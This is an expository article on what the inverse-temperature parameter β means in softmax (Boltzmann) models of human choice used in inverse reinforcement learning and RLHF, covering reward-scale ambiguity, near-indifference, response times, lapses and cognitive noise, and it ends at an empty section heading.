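# What the inverse temperature of a noisy-rational human model represents

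## The softmax choice rule and the number in it

The inverse temperature, usually written β (beta), is a number in a common mathematical model of human choice. The model assumes that people don't always pick the best option but do pick better options more often than worse ones, and β sets how much more often. It matters most in a branch of computer science that tries to infer what people want from what they choose. Anyone building a system to do this has to give β a value, which determines how much any single choice counts as evidence.

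Most of this work uses two families of methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program (the learner) takes demonstrations from a person (the chooser), such as a record of someone driving a route, and computes a reward function that would account for the demonstrations. A reward function gives each possible behaviour a number, higher for what the person wants more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit chatbots to people's preferences, the chooser marks the better of two outputs, repeatedly for different pairs, and the learner fits the reward function to those comparisons.

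Neither method works well without some assumption about mistakes. Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee on nine mornings out of ten. A learner that assumes she is infallible must treat each choice as a hard constraint that whatever she picked was worth at least as much to her as what she left. Nine mornings require tea to be at least as good as coffee, and the tenth requires the reverse, so the learner must conclude that she values the two drinks exactly equally, even though she obviously prefers tea. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write out constraints of this form for a dozen kinds of human feedback. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed perfect demonstrators, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, but researchers soon moved to a model that allows for error.

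### The rule and its limits

That model is the softmax choice rule, which many authors call the Boltzmann or noisy-rational model. The probability that the chooser picks option A from a set of options is

P(A) = exp(β × r(A)) / [sum of exp(β × r) over every option in the set]

where r is the reward of an option to the chooser. To apply it, multiply each option's reward by β, take the exponential, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Jeon and colleagues use the one formula for comparisons and demonstrations alike. In a comparison the options are the two on the screen, and in a demonstration they are all the courses of action the person could have shown. Where a task unfolds step by step, authors often replace r with the long-run value of an action, which counts its immediate reward and whatever follows from it.

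With only two options the rule shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

and a little algebra turns this into its most useful form:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β × (r(A) − r(B))

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A over B. It equals β times the reward difference, so each unit of difference multiplies the odds by exp(β). For a reward difference of 1, the chooser takes the better option 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 99.3% at β = 5. Smaller and larger differences give the following probabilities.

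| β | Difference of 0.1 | Difference of 1 | Difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0, rewards have no effect and every option is equally likely. As β grows towards infinity, all the probability moves to the best option, or splits evenly among the best if several tie, and the learner again faces the hard constraints of the tea drinker example. In between, the rule makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. At β = 1, the chooser takes the worse of two options about 27% of the time when its reward is one unit lower, and about 5% of the time when it is three units lower. Many papers leave β out, which, as Ghosal and colleagues point out, amounts to setting it to 1.

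The log-odds of choosing A over B do not depend on any third option. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an example where this produces the wrong probabilities. There are eleven candidate responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule counts each wording as a separate option, so it gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability in total and the one distinct response about 9%. Changing β does not help, because β cancels out when the rewards are equal.

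A learner uses the rule to infer rewards from choices. It starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, computes how probable the observed choice would be under each, and shifts its belief towards those that make the choice more probable (this is Bayes' theorem). Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about the tea drinker, that tea is better than coffee by one unit and that coffee is better than tea by one unit. If she picks tea once, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis go up by a factor of exp(β), which is 1.6 at β = 0.5, 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 2 and 148 at β = 5. At β = 0 the choice provides no evidence. Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the learner's belief concentrates on fewer and fewer reward functions as the assumed β rises. β therefore determines both how erratic the chooser is predicted to be and how much the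 learner infers from her choices. Some of the disagreement over its meaning arises because authors have one of these roles in mind but describe the other.

### The same rule with a random term

The softmax rule has an equivalent form that looks quite different. In this version the chooser always takes the option with the highest score, but the score is the option's reward plus a random term:

score of A = r(A) + ε(A) / β

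Each ε is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. Its standard deviation is about 1.28, so the random term in the score has a standard deviation of 1.28/β, which is 2.6 units of reward at β = 0.5 and 0.26 at β = 5. At β = 2, an option worth one unit less than its rival gets the higher score in 12% of draws, and the better option wins the other 88%, as in the table. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the reward by β instead of dividing the noise by it, which doesn't change which option scores highest. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also describes human annotators this way, with a noise scale τ in place of 1/β. The two-option formula follows because the difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a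 logistic distribution.

The softmax formula doesn't specify what the random term represents. Kaufmann and colleagues introduce it as a disturbance in how the human perceives an option's worth. Pitis, summarising a result from random utility theory, calls it unobserved value noise, but value that an observer can't see may be clear to the person choosing. For example, the tea drinker may have coffee whenever she has slept badly, in which case she follows a fixed rule and never errs. To an observer who doesn't know how she slept, her choices will still look something like random draws that favour tea. If the hidden influences on a person's choices happen to follow a Gumbel distribution, the softmax rule will fit those choices exactly.

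A good fit also cannot show which explanation of the formula is true, because very different premises lead to the same formula. Pitis tabulates derivations from a consistency condition on choices, from Gumbel noise, from a cost on processing information and from several other starting points. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a chooser who settles for an option that is good enough on average. Comparisons between two options, which RLHF usually uses, are even weaker evidence. Pitis notes that with only two options, the consistency condition allows any increasing function of the value difference, so it does not require the exponential form.

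### One number under many names

Papers that use this formula describe its one free number, β, in different ways. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a psychological study of how people guess one another's goals, calls β the "level of determinism" in a person's actions. Jeon and colleagues write that it "models how rational the human is", and *Human irrationality* (2021) calls it the "rationality constant". Kaufmann and colleagues write that it "reflects the precision of the human labeler". The economics literature on quantal response also uses the term precision, according to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that standard practice takes β to capture the "overall noisiness of human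 feedback", even though β goes up as the noise goes down.

The number can also represent confidence in the person choosing. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) writes it as α and defines it as the "degree of confidence we have" in an expert's ability to choose well. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it as β and also describes it as "confidence in the demonstrator's optimality".

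Some of this is only inconsistent notation. In physics, a higher temperature means more disorder, and β is called the inverse temperature because it is one divided by the temperature. Ramachandran and Amir follow this convention and give the temperature as 1/α. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls β a "temperature parameter", even though β multiplies the value in its formula, so a larger β means less randomness. Ghosal and colleagues warn in a footnote that other authors write α or use 1/β. Readers should therefore check each paper's formula to see whether a large value means more or less randomness.

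The rest of the disagreement is substantive. Determinism is a property of behaviour, and a person's behaviour can be highly deterministic while reliably wrong. Rationality is an evaluation of the person. Confidence belongs to the observer, and can change when the observer learns something even if the person observed stays the same. Ghosal and colleagues switch between these meanings within a single paper. In their abstract, the coefficient captures "how much noise or entropy we expect to see", which concerns the observer's expectations. In their introduction, it captures "how good of an optimizer the human is", which concerns the person's ability. The two coincide if the observer's model of the person is right and lack of ability is the only thing that makes the person's choices vary.

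### Where the randomness sits

The names can be sorted by whether each author attributes the randomness to the options, the chooser or the learner's model.

Someone may choose erratically because the options are close in value, as when a clear-headed person wavers between two holiday cottages that are about equally good. In the table above, 62% appears twice, once for a reward difference of 1 at β = 0.5 and once for a difference of 0.1 at β = 5. Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward difference, so a 62% rate fits a muddled chooser with a clear preference as well as it fits a sharp one facing a near-tie. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the noise with a scale σ, the counterpart of 1/β, and interprets σ as a "limit of discernibility". A person who must pick between two options she cannot tell apart will sometimes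 pick the worse one. The paper's alternative model lets her answer that she cannot rank them, which removes these forced errors. The limit belongs to the person, but whether it causes errors depends on the options she is given.

Most of the names attribute the randomness to the person choosing. Baker and colleagues allow for noise in how people carry out their plans. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the softmax rule to model a person's inability to optimise her true reward, which it distinguishes from not knowing what the reward is. Her estimate of the rewards becomes accurate with experience while β stays the same, so she can end up knowing what everything is worth to her and still choose erratically. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) draws on a theory in which β represents the energy a person can use to find out which actions are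 good. These accounts differ a good deal, but in each of them β describes the person, and someone else facing the same options could have a different β.

The last place is the learner's model, and here the chooser need not be random. Horter and colleagues come close to this view in their method, which uses a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias shaped a given comparison, and lowers β for that comparison as the estimate rises. A low β in this scheme marks a comparison that the learner should discount. It is a poor measure of how unpredictable the annotator was, because people who fall for a well-known bias tend to err in the same direction.

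Baker and colleagues open with an example that shows how much can depend on the model. A woman walking down a street suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically on the way to her destination, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Baker and colleagues build one model for each explanation. The simplest gives her a single fixed destination and can explain the turn only by assigning her a low β. The second lets her destination change along the way and the third allows stops on the route, so either can explain the turn without treating her behavior as erratic.

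In the first experiment, 16 people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged which of three marked goals each figure was heading for. The model with changeable goals predicted their judgments best. Its best-fitting β was 2, so it still treated the figures' movements as somewhat noisy, but it also allowed a change of direction to be explained by a change of goal. A learner that switches from the first model to the second can therefore raise its estimate of the woman's β even if her steps stay the same.

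## Near-indifference: weak preferences that look like noise

A learner can also change its estimate of β without changing its model of the chooser at all, simply by measuring reward in different units. Multiply every reward by a positive constant c and divide β by c. Each exponent in the softmax rule becomes

(β / c) × (c × r) = β × r

so every choice probability stays as it was. A person with β = 2 who faces a reward difference of 1 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 who faces a difference of 2, or one with β = 0.02 who faces a difference of 100. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". To say that human annotators have a β of about 1 is like saying that a town is 5 away.

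An analyst can fix the scale by convention, and Li and Xu (2026) discuss two ways of doing so in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, where they write the noise as σ = 1/β. The first sets σ to 1 and leaves the scale in the rewards. The second gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, which makes β easy to interpret because it equals the log-odds of choosing the best outcome over the worst. Li and Xu point out that σ still has meaning only relative to the normalisation. Under the second convention, β is low both for someone who hardly minds which outcome she gets and for someone who minds a great deal but answers carelessly.

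The ambiguity is harmless if a learner only has to predict a person's next choice or find her favourite option, because it needs only the product of β and reward. It matters when a program has to act for someone who picks the better of two options 62% of the time. She may be nearly indifferent and choose with little noise, or she may have a clear preference and choose with a lot of noise. She loses little from a wrong pick in the first case but would lose far more in the second, where it would be worth asking her more questions first.

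### Two annotators

Suppose one annotator picks the better of two replies 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time. Their log-odds are 1 and 2. If they share a reward function in which the better reply is worth one unit more, their β values are also 1 and 2. If the unit is ten times smaller, the same difference counts as 10 and the β values become 0.1 and 0.2, but their ratio is still 1 to 2. So when people share a reward function, the ratio of their β values is meaningful even if the individual values are not.

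If they don't share one, both annotators may have a β of 1, and the second may care twice as much which reply wins. She could even be the noisier of the two, since a β of 0.5 and a reward difference of 4 also produce a rate of 88%.

Collecting more comparisons won't show whether the second annotator cares more or has a higher β. If she cares twice as much as the first annotator about everything, her log-odds are double on every pair, just as they would be if her β were doubled. More data can only rule out the simplest explanations. For example, if her log-odds were double on questions of accuracy but no higher on questions of tone, no single ratio of β values would fit, and the two annotators would have to be weighing things differently.

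Researchers who pool data from many people usually assume a shared reward function. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Preference Learning with Response Time* and describe it as common in the field. Under this assumption, the second annotator can only be the more reliable one, and it is then easy to conclude that she is more skilled.

### Choice frequency as strength of preference

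Comparisons within one person are more reliable. If she picks A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time, the second reward difference is twice the first, whatever her β is, as long as it is the same for both pairs.

The idea that choice frequencies measure strength of preference is much older than reward learning. The economics paper *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; final version 2021) traces it to Gustav Fechner's work on perception in 1860 and a theorem Gérard Debreu published in 1958. In perception experiments, people pick the brighter of two lights or the louder of two sounds more reliably when the difference is larger. Mosteller and Nogee found the same pattern for gambles in 1951. They treated bets that a person accepted about half the time as points of indifference and used them to estimate how much that person valued various sums of money. In the remaining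 bets, people chose the better option more often when its estimated advantage was larger.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a model Fechnerian if the noisy difference in utility has the same distribution for every pair of options except for its mean. The softmax rule with a single β is one such model. In such a model, if a person chooses x over z more often than y over z, then x has higher utility than y.

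The conclusion can fail if β varies from pair to pair. Suppose a reader picks reply x over reply z 73% of the time and reply y over z 88% of the time. If β is constant, y is better than x. But y may be a close variant of z, which makes the two easy for her to compare, so β is 2 for that pair. x may be written in a different style from z, so β is only 0.5 for that pair. Then x is worth 2 units more than z and y is worth 1 unit more, so x is the best of the three.

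Nobody observes utility directly, so choices alone cannot test the premise, and conclusions can depend heavily on it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Buschena and Zilberman from 2000 on theories of risky choice. Their data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory when they assumed constant noise, but none of the alternatives improved on expected utility when they let the noise vary.

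Without any assumption about the noise, choice frequencies don't even establish which option a person prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which someone repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of winning 20. Her utility for money is the amount raised to the power α, which varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 as her taste for risk changes. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but its utility is then at most 0.83 higher than the gamble's. The other 40% of the time, the gamble's utility is up to 2.31 higher. Averaged over all choices, the gamble's utility is higher by about 0.05. The softmax rule assumes symmetric noise in a choice between two options, so a learner that uses it will infer that she prefers the sure payment.

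### Known rewards and "about equal" answers

One way to separate β from the reward is to know the reward from another source. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for preference learning in which simulated teachers compare short clips of simulated robots. Each task has its own reward function, so the experimenters know exactly how much better one clip is than another. One of the teachers follows the softmax rule with β = 1, which has a definite meaning here because the reward is known.

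Even so, that meaning depends on the task, because the teacher compares the total reward in each clip. If one robot earns 0.1 more per step than the other, the teacher prefers its clip 73% of the time when the clips last 10 steps and 99.3% of the time when they last 50.

This approach has limited use with real people because it requires knowing the reward, which is what the learner is supposed to infer. A developer could include some questions for which the size of the reward difference is known and estimate β from those. The estimate would apply to the other questions only if people were equally erratic on both kinds.

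A second approach is to let people say that they have no clear preference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, study robots that learn a user's reward function by showing pairs of possible movements. They add a third answer, "About Equal", and a threshold δ for the smallest difference the user can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (r(A) − r(B))))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

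At δ = 0, the "about equal" answer disappears and the model reduces to the softmax rule with β = 1. At δ = 1, the value used in the main simulations, a user facing a reward difference of 1 picks the better option 50% of the time, picks the worse one 12% of the time and answers "about equal" 38% of the time. If she had to choose, she would pick the worse option 27% of the time.

We can use the extra answer to distinguish the two people who each pick the better option 62% of the time. If the threshold is measured in units of reward, so that β multiplies both the threshold and the reward difference, and both people have a threshold of 0.4, they would answer as follows.

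| Chooser | Better option | Worse option | About equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference: β = 5, difference of 0.1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| Noisy chooser: β = 0.5, difference of 1 | 57% | 33% | 9% |

The separation depends on both people having the same threshold, though. If the noisy chooser had a threshold of 4, her answers would match the other person's exactly, because β × δ would be 2 for both. The threshold serves as the unit of reward, so a learner that compares people this way has to assume they all have the same threshold.

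Bıyık and colleagues also tested the method without giving the robot the user's threshold. They drew each simulated user's threshold at random from the range 0 to 2 and had the robot estimate it along with the reward. The robot learned less well than when it was given the threshold, but still better than it did from forced choices.

In their main simulations, with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, the third answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The ties were also informative, since the robot learned more slowly on three of the four tasks when the researchers discarded them.

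A learner can also create near-indifference through the questions it asks. One popular method picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses about the reward. With this method, a robot that knows only that its user likes some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second would ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical options scores as high on this method's criterion as any question can. Their alternative favours questions that the user can answer confidently but whose answers the robot can't predict.

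Fifteen participants tried both methods on two simulated tasks, and 12 tried them on a real robot arm, all without the "about equal" option this time. Participants rated the newer method's questions easier on all three tasks, and on both simulated tasks they reported less often that they couldn't tell the options apart. A learner that attributed inconsistent answers to a noisy person would have estimated a lower β for the same participants when they answered the older method's questions.

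Experiments with simulated teachers give a rough idea of how much it matters whether a learner receives ties or wrong answers when two options are close. One of the teachers built by Lee and colleagues declares a tie whenever the total rewards of two clips differ by less than a threshold, and otherwise answers perfectly. In training a four-legged robot to walk, this teacher produced better results than a perfect teacher who always named a winner. The two learning algorithms tested often did poorly with the β = 1 teacher and with a teacher who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Both of those teachers also make mistakes on clear cases, so these results aren't a clean comparison of ties with coin flips.

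### Response times

People take longer to choose between options that are closer in value. This holds for favourite colours, for decisions about risk, and even when psychologists ask which of two numbers is larger. A slow answer may therefore indicate a weak preference.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that response times can replace assumptions about noise. They assume that utilities fluctuate from one occasion to the next and that a larger momentary difference between two options always leads to a faster choice. Let p be the probability that the person chooses x over y, and let F(x) and F(y) be the shares of her choices of x and of y that she has made by time t. If

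F(y) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F(x) at every time t

then x is worth at least as much to her as y on average, whatever the shape of the noise. In other words, x must be at least level with y at every cut-off time, counting only the choices made by then. In the gambling example neither option passes this test. The fastest choices are all for the gamble, because only the gamble is ever ahead by more than 0.83, but over all choices the sure payment leads by 60 to 40. An analyst who relies on the theorem would draw no conclusion, and so would avoid the wrong one.

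A second theorem removes the need for a constant β. It assumes that the noise is symmetric around the true difference v, though its spread may vary from pair to pair. A person chooses the worse option when the momentary difference falls below zero, and under this assumption that happens exactly as often as the difference rises above 2v. If she picks the better option 73% of the time, the difference exceeds 2v 27% of the time, and these are the fastest 37% of her choices of that option (27 divided by 73). The slowest choice in this group takes as long as a choice made when the difference is exactly 2v, regardless of how noisy the pair is. For a pair on which she picks the better option 88% of the time, the corresponding response time is at the 14th percentile.

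For the reader with three replies, an analyst would compare the 37th percentile of her times for choosing x over z with the 14th percentile for y over z. The time for x would be shorter, which correctly implies that x is better than y even though she picks x less reliably. The method requires many choices between the same options. It also assumes that a difference of a given size takes equally long to act on in every pair, which would be false if she needed extra time to read x.

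A more detailed model gives β a meaning of its own. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a barrier at +a or −a. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward difference u. It follows that

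P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a × u))

average decision time = (a / u) × [P(better option) − P(worse option)]

The first line is the softmax rule with β = 2a, so β now represents caution, meaning how much evidence the person wants before she commits. The second line lets us tell caution from strength of preference. For the two annotators, it gives these times, in the model's units.

| Annotator | Barrier a | Reward difference u | Picks better reply | Average time |
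|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Second, if she cares more | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Second, if she is more cautious | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |

If the second annotator is slightly faster than the first, she cares more. If she takes three times as long, she is more cautious.

This works only because the model assumes the evidence is equally noisy for everyone. Halving a person's barrier, reward difference and noise standard deviation together changes neither her choices nor her response times. The second row of the table therefore also fits an annotator with the same weak preference as the first (u = 0.5), but with half the noise standard deviation and a barrier of 0.5. Response times can distinguish a strong preference from caution, but not from clear perception.

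Li and colleagues score each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average score by the average decision time. This gives u/a, the strength of the preference divided by the person's caution, without estimating the two separately. Choices alone give 2a × u. A learner that uses only choices therefore overestimates how much a cautious person cares, while one that uses the ratio underestimates it. Neither error changes the inferred ranking of her options, and the learner in their study only has to find her favourite.

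In tests on simulated users whose parameters came from three datasets of human choices and response times, adding the times led to fewer mistakes about a user's favourite option on all three datasets. The benefit came mainly from strong preferences. With a = 1, doubling the reward difference from 3 to 6 halves the decision time, but raises the probability of choosing the better option only from 99.8% to over 99.99%. Doubling the difference from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens the decision by only about 1%. A slow answer can therefore suggest that two options are nearly tied, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how small the difference is.

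Sawarni and colleagues extend the approach to neural-network reward models and design a training objective that is insensitive to small errors in the estimated response times. For simple linear rewards, they prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially when response times are included. They also tested their method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples, and it recovered rewards more accurately than choices alone did. But they simulated both the choices and the times with the diffusion model of decision-making, so the result indicates how much response times would help if people decided as that model assumes. It does not show whether they do.

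The main objection is that response times depend on much besides strength of preference. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier varies with the person and the task. The learner also has to subtract the time someone spends taking in the options, which they acknowledge may depend on the text. Li and colleagues warn that crowdsourced workers' attention can wander.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with weaker assumptions. It compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and uses only their order. The reward model then learns to assign larger reward differences to comparisons the annotator answered faster. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, where each group had its own random speed, the method needed 61 to 83% of the data to match standard training on choices alone. A rival method that applied one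 response-time formula to everybody did worse than standard training.

The response times did not help on MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, with four annotations per comparison. The researchers suspect that the recorded times were misleading because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Ranking the same comparisons by how much the annotators agreed raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Using the workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised it by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

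Agreement among annotators is a choice frequency measured across people instead of occasions, so its success is better evidence for Fechner's idea than for using response times. It also depends on Fechner's premise, because four annotators may disagree about a clear case through carelessness, or about a near-tie even when they are careful.

Comparing response times only within one annotator also discards differences in speed between annotators. The learner would need those differences to tell whether the second annotator cares more than the first or is only more cautious.

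## Cognitive noise: random error inside the chooser

Response times and "about equal" answers help a learner find out how close two options are, but they don't explain why a person who prefers A to B would ever pick B. The most common explanation is that she made a mistake. On this view, she has a settled reward function and a noisy mind, and once the reward scale is fixed, β measures how noisy her mind is.

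This interpretation goes beyond the softmax formula. It implies that whenever a person picks the worse option, she is wrong by her own standards, so a program would serve her better by acting on her reward function than by copying her choices. That isn't true of the tea drinker who has coffee after a bad night, and a program that brought her tea every morning would sometimes bring the wrong drink.

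### Where the noise can enter

Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats. She may click on the wrong listing, which is noise in carrying out the choice. She may know all the facts and still value the balcony more today than yesterday, although her tastes haven't changed, which is noise in judging what each option is worth. Or she may make a mistake earlier, when estimating the commute time from each flat, which is noise in inference or planning.

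These sources of error are hard to tell apart from choices alone. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, point out that a softmax rule for picking a response is indistinguishable from a fixed amount of noise added to the evidence just before the choice. The source still matters, because each one predicts a different pattern of errors. Someone is equally likely to click on the wrong listing whatever the flats are worth. An error in judging their worth changes the choice only if it is larger than the difference in worth between them. Errors in inference can build up with the number of steps.

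### Lapses and softmax errors

A lapse is a choice that a person makes at random with a fixed probability λ, whatever the options are worth. Adding lapses to the softmax rule gives

P(A over B) = (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))) + λ / 2

The two kinds of error depend differently on the size of the reward difference. The table shows how often a person picks the worse option.

| Reward difference | Softmax errors only (β = 1) | Lapses only (λ = 10%) | Both |
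|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 5% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5% | 5.0% |

Softmax errors become very rare as the stakes rise, but lapses, in which a person answers at random, do not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed both kinds of error in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early RLHF paper in which people compared short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They modeled each rater as having a 10% chance of answering at random and otherwise following the softmax rule. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of error, even when one clip is far better.

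The lapse term limits how much a learner can infer from one choice. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses, that A is better by 10 units and that B is better by 10 units. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, a single choice of A multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by about 22,000. With a 10% lapse rate, the factor is about 19 (95% divided by 5%), and no reward difference can raise it above 19.

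A learner without a lapse term has to fit lapses by lowering β. If a person with β = 1 and a 10% lapse rate answers only questions with a reward difference of 10, she will be wrong 5% of the time, and the learner will estimate her β at about 0.29. It will then predict that she is right 57% of the time when the difference is 1, although she would be right 71% of the time.

### Repeated choices and dominated options

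One way to study noise is to ask people the same question twice. Loomes and Sugden (1998) did this with lotteries in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, and *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) reports the counts. Ninety-two people made 45 choices between two lotteries, then made the same choices again. In 40 of the pairs, each lottery had some advantage over the other, and people changed their answers in 676 of those 3,680 cases (18.4%). Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a mistake, so if everyone had the same error rate on every pair, they would have picked the worse lottery about 10% of the time.

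Some of these changes could reflect a gradual shift in what people wanted, such as a tendency to become more cautious as they repeat choices. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on variable behaviour, cites an analysis that allowed for this tendency. More than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent.

In the other five pairs, one lottery dominated the other, usually because it offered a 5-point higher chance of the best prize and a 5-point lower chance of the worst. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the dominant lottery, whatever their attitude to risk. People took the dominated lottery in 13 of 920 choices (1.4%). They changed their answers on 2.4% of these pairs, according to Sanborn and colleagues.

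Since a random pick lands on the dominated lottery half the time, this result means that lapses made up at most about 2.8% of the choices, too few to explain a reversal rate of 18%. Lapses were also much rarer than Christiano and colleagues assumed, although people may well lapse more often when rating video clips.

The result is also hard to explain with softmax errors. The expected values were mostly closer together in the dominated pairs than in the others, so if reward is expected money, the softmax rule predicts at least as many errors in the dominated pairs. Loomes and colleagues illustrate the problem with two lotteries, one giving an even chance of €20 or nothing and the other an even chance of €20 or 5 cents. If each lottery's value has its own independent error, the difference of 2.5 cents will hardly matter, and people will choose the worse lottery almost half the time. Loomes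 and Sugden found that a model with such errors predicted more dominated choices than people made, while a model with only a constant error rate generally did poorly.

The errors need not be independent, however. If someone overrates €20 today, she will overrate it in both lotteries, and the error will cancel out. In the random preference model, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1963, the person draws a whole utility function at random on each occasion and applies it to both options. Every function favours more money, so she never takes a dominated lottery, but she may still waver between a safe lottery and a risky one. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared several models on choices by 92 people, and the best fit combined random preferences with occasional lapses.

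Loomes and colleagues also compared the two accounts without using dominated options. Six times for each lottery, they asked people what sure sum would be as good as the lottery and what chance of winning €120 would be as good. If each lottery has its own error, a lottery with a noisier value should produce more scattered answers to both questions. If the person's taste for risk fluctuates, the lottery with more scattered answers to one question should have less scattered answers to the other.

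Two of their lotteries offer a 25% chance of €84 and an 80% chance of €22. If a person's utility for money is the amount raised to a power that varies between 0.5 (cautious) and 1 (neutral), her answers would vary over these ranges.

| Lottery | Equivalent sure sum | Equivalent chance of €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of €84 | €5.25 to €21.00 | 17.5% to 20.9% |
| 80% chance of €22 | €14.08 to €17.60 | 14.7% to 34.3% |

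The order reverses because a small chance of €120 is also a long shot. When she feels cautious, both this and the 25% chance of €84 lose appeal, so the comparison between them hardly changes. Loomes and colleagues concluded that their data raised serious doubts about independent errors and fitted random preferences better.

Whether random preferences still count as noise is debatable. Sanborn and colleagues classify the random draw of a utility function as noise in the mind's calculations. Loomes and colleagues describe it as a change in mood or state of mind, which would mean that the person's reward function isn't settled. A modeler who wants to keep both a settled reward function and independent errors can add a first step in which people discard plainly dominated options, as Kahneman and Tversky did in prospect theory. The softmax rule would then apply only to the remaining options.

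### Errors in working things out

A person choosing between these lotteries can see all the relevant facts. In many other choices she must first work something out, and Drugowitsch and colleagues measured how much noise this reasoning adds. Their participants watched a series of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, or "cards", at about three per second, and then said which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each card gave weak evidence. An ideal reasoner would add up the evidence from all the cards and name the deck with the highest total.

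The researchers considered noise in seeing the tilt, in weighing and adding up the evidence, and in selecting a response. They modelled response selection as a softmax rule with its own β. Selection noise enters once per trial, so it should be the same after 16 cards as after 2, whereas noise in adding up the evidence enters with every card. The observed variability rose almost linearly with the number of cards, which ruled out response selection as the main source.

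Noise in seeing the cards would also accumulate. But it could explain the errors only if people were unable to distinguish tilts about 20 degrees apart, and a second group who judged single cards could distinguish tilts 2.4 degrees apart. A model with all three sources of noise attributed 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second to inference, and 5.5% and 3.2% to response selection.

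A learner that models these participants as ideal reasoners who follow a softmax rule will therefore infer a β that mostly reflects noise in their reasoning. This β also falls as the problem gets longer. Quadrupling the number of cards roughly quadruples the noise variance, which roughly halves β, even though the person and the reward for a correct answer stay the same.

A third experiment secretly repeated whole sequences of cards to see whether people made the same mistakes again. About two thirds of the variability was random. The rest came from consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards. Inattention probably doesn't explain the random part, because the model had a separate term for lapses and accuracy stayed stable over the session.

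The experiment supports the idea that the mind is noisy, but most of the noise arose before the stage that the softmax rule describes. An annotator who checks a long proof before choosing the better of two replies may accumulate errors in a similar way, and her β would then be lower for longer replies. The results apply less directly to planning, because participants in the card task had to combine evidence but not think through a series of actions.

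### Variation that people choose

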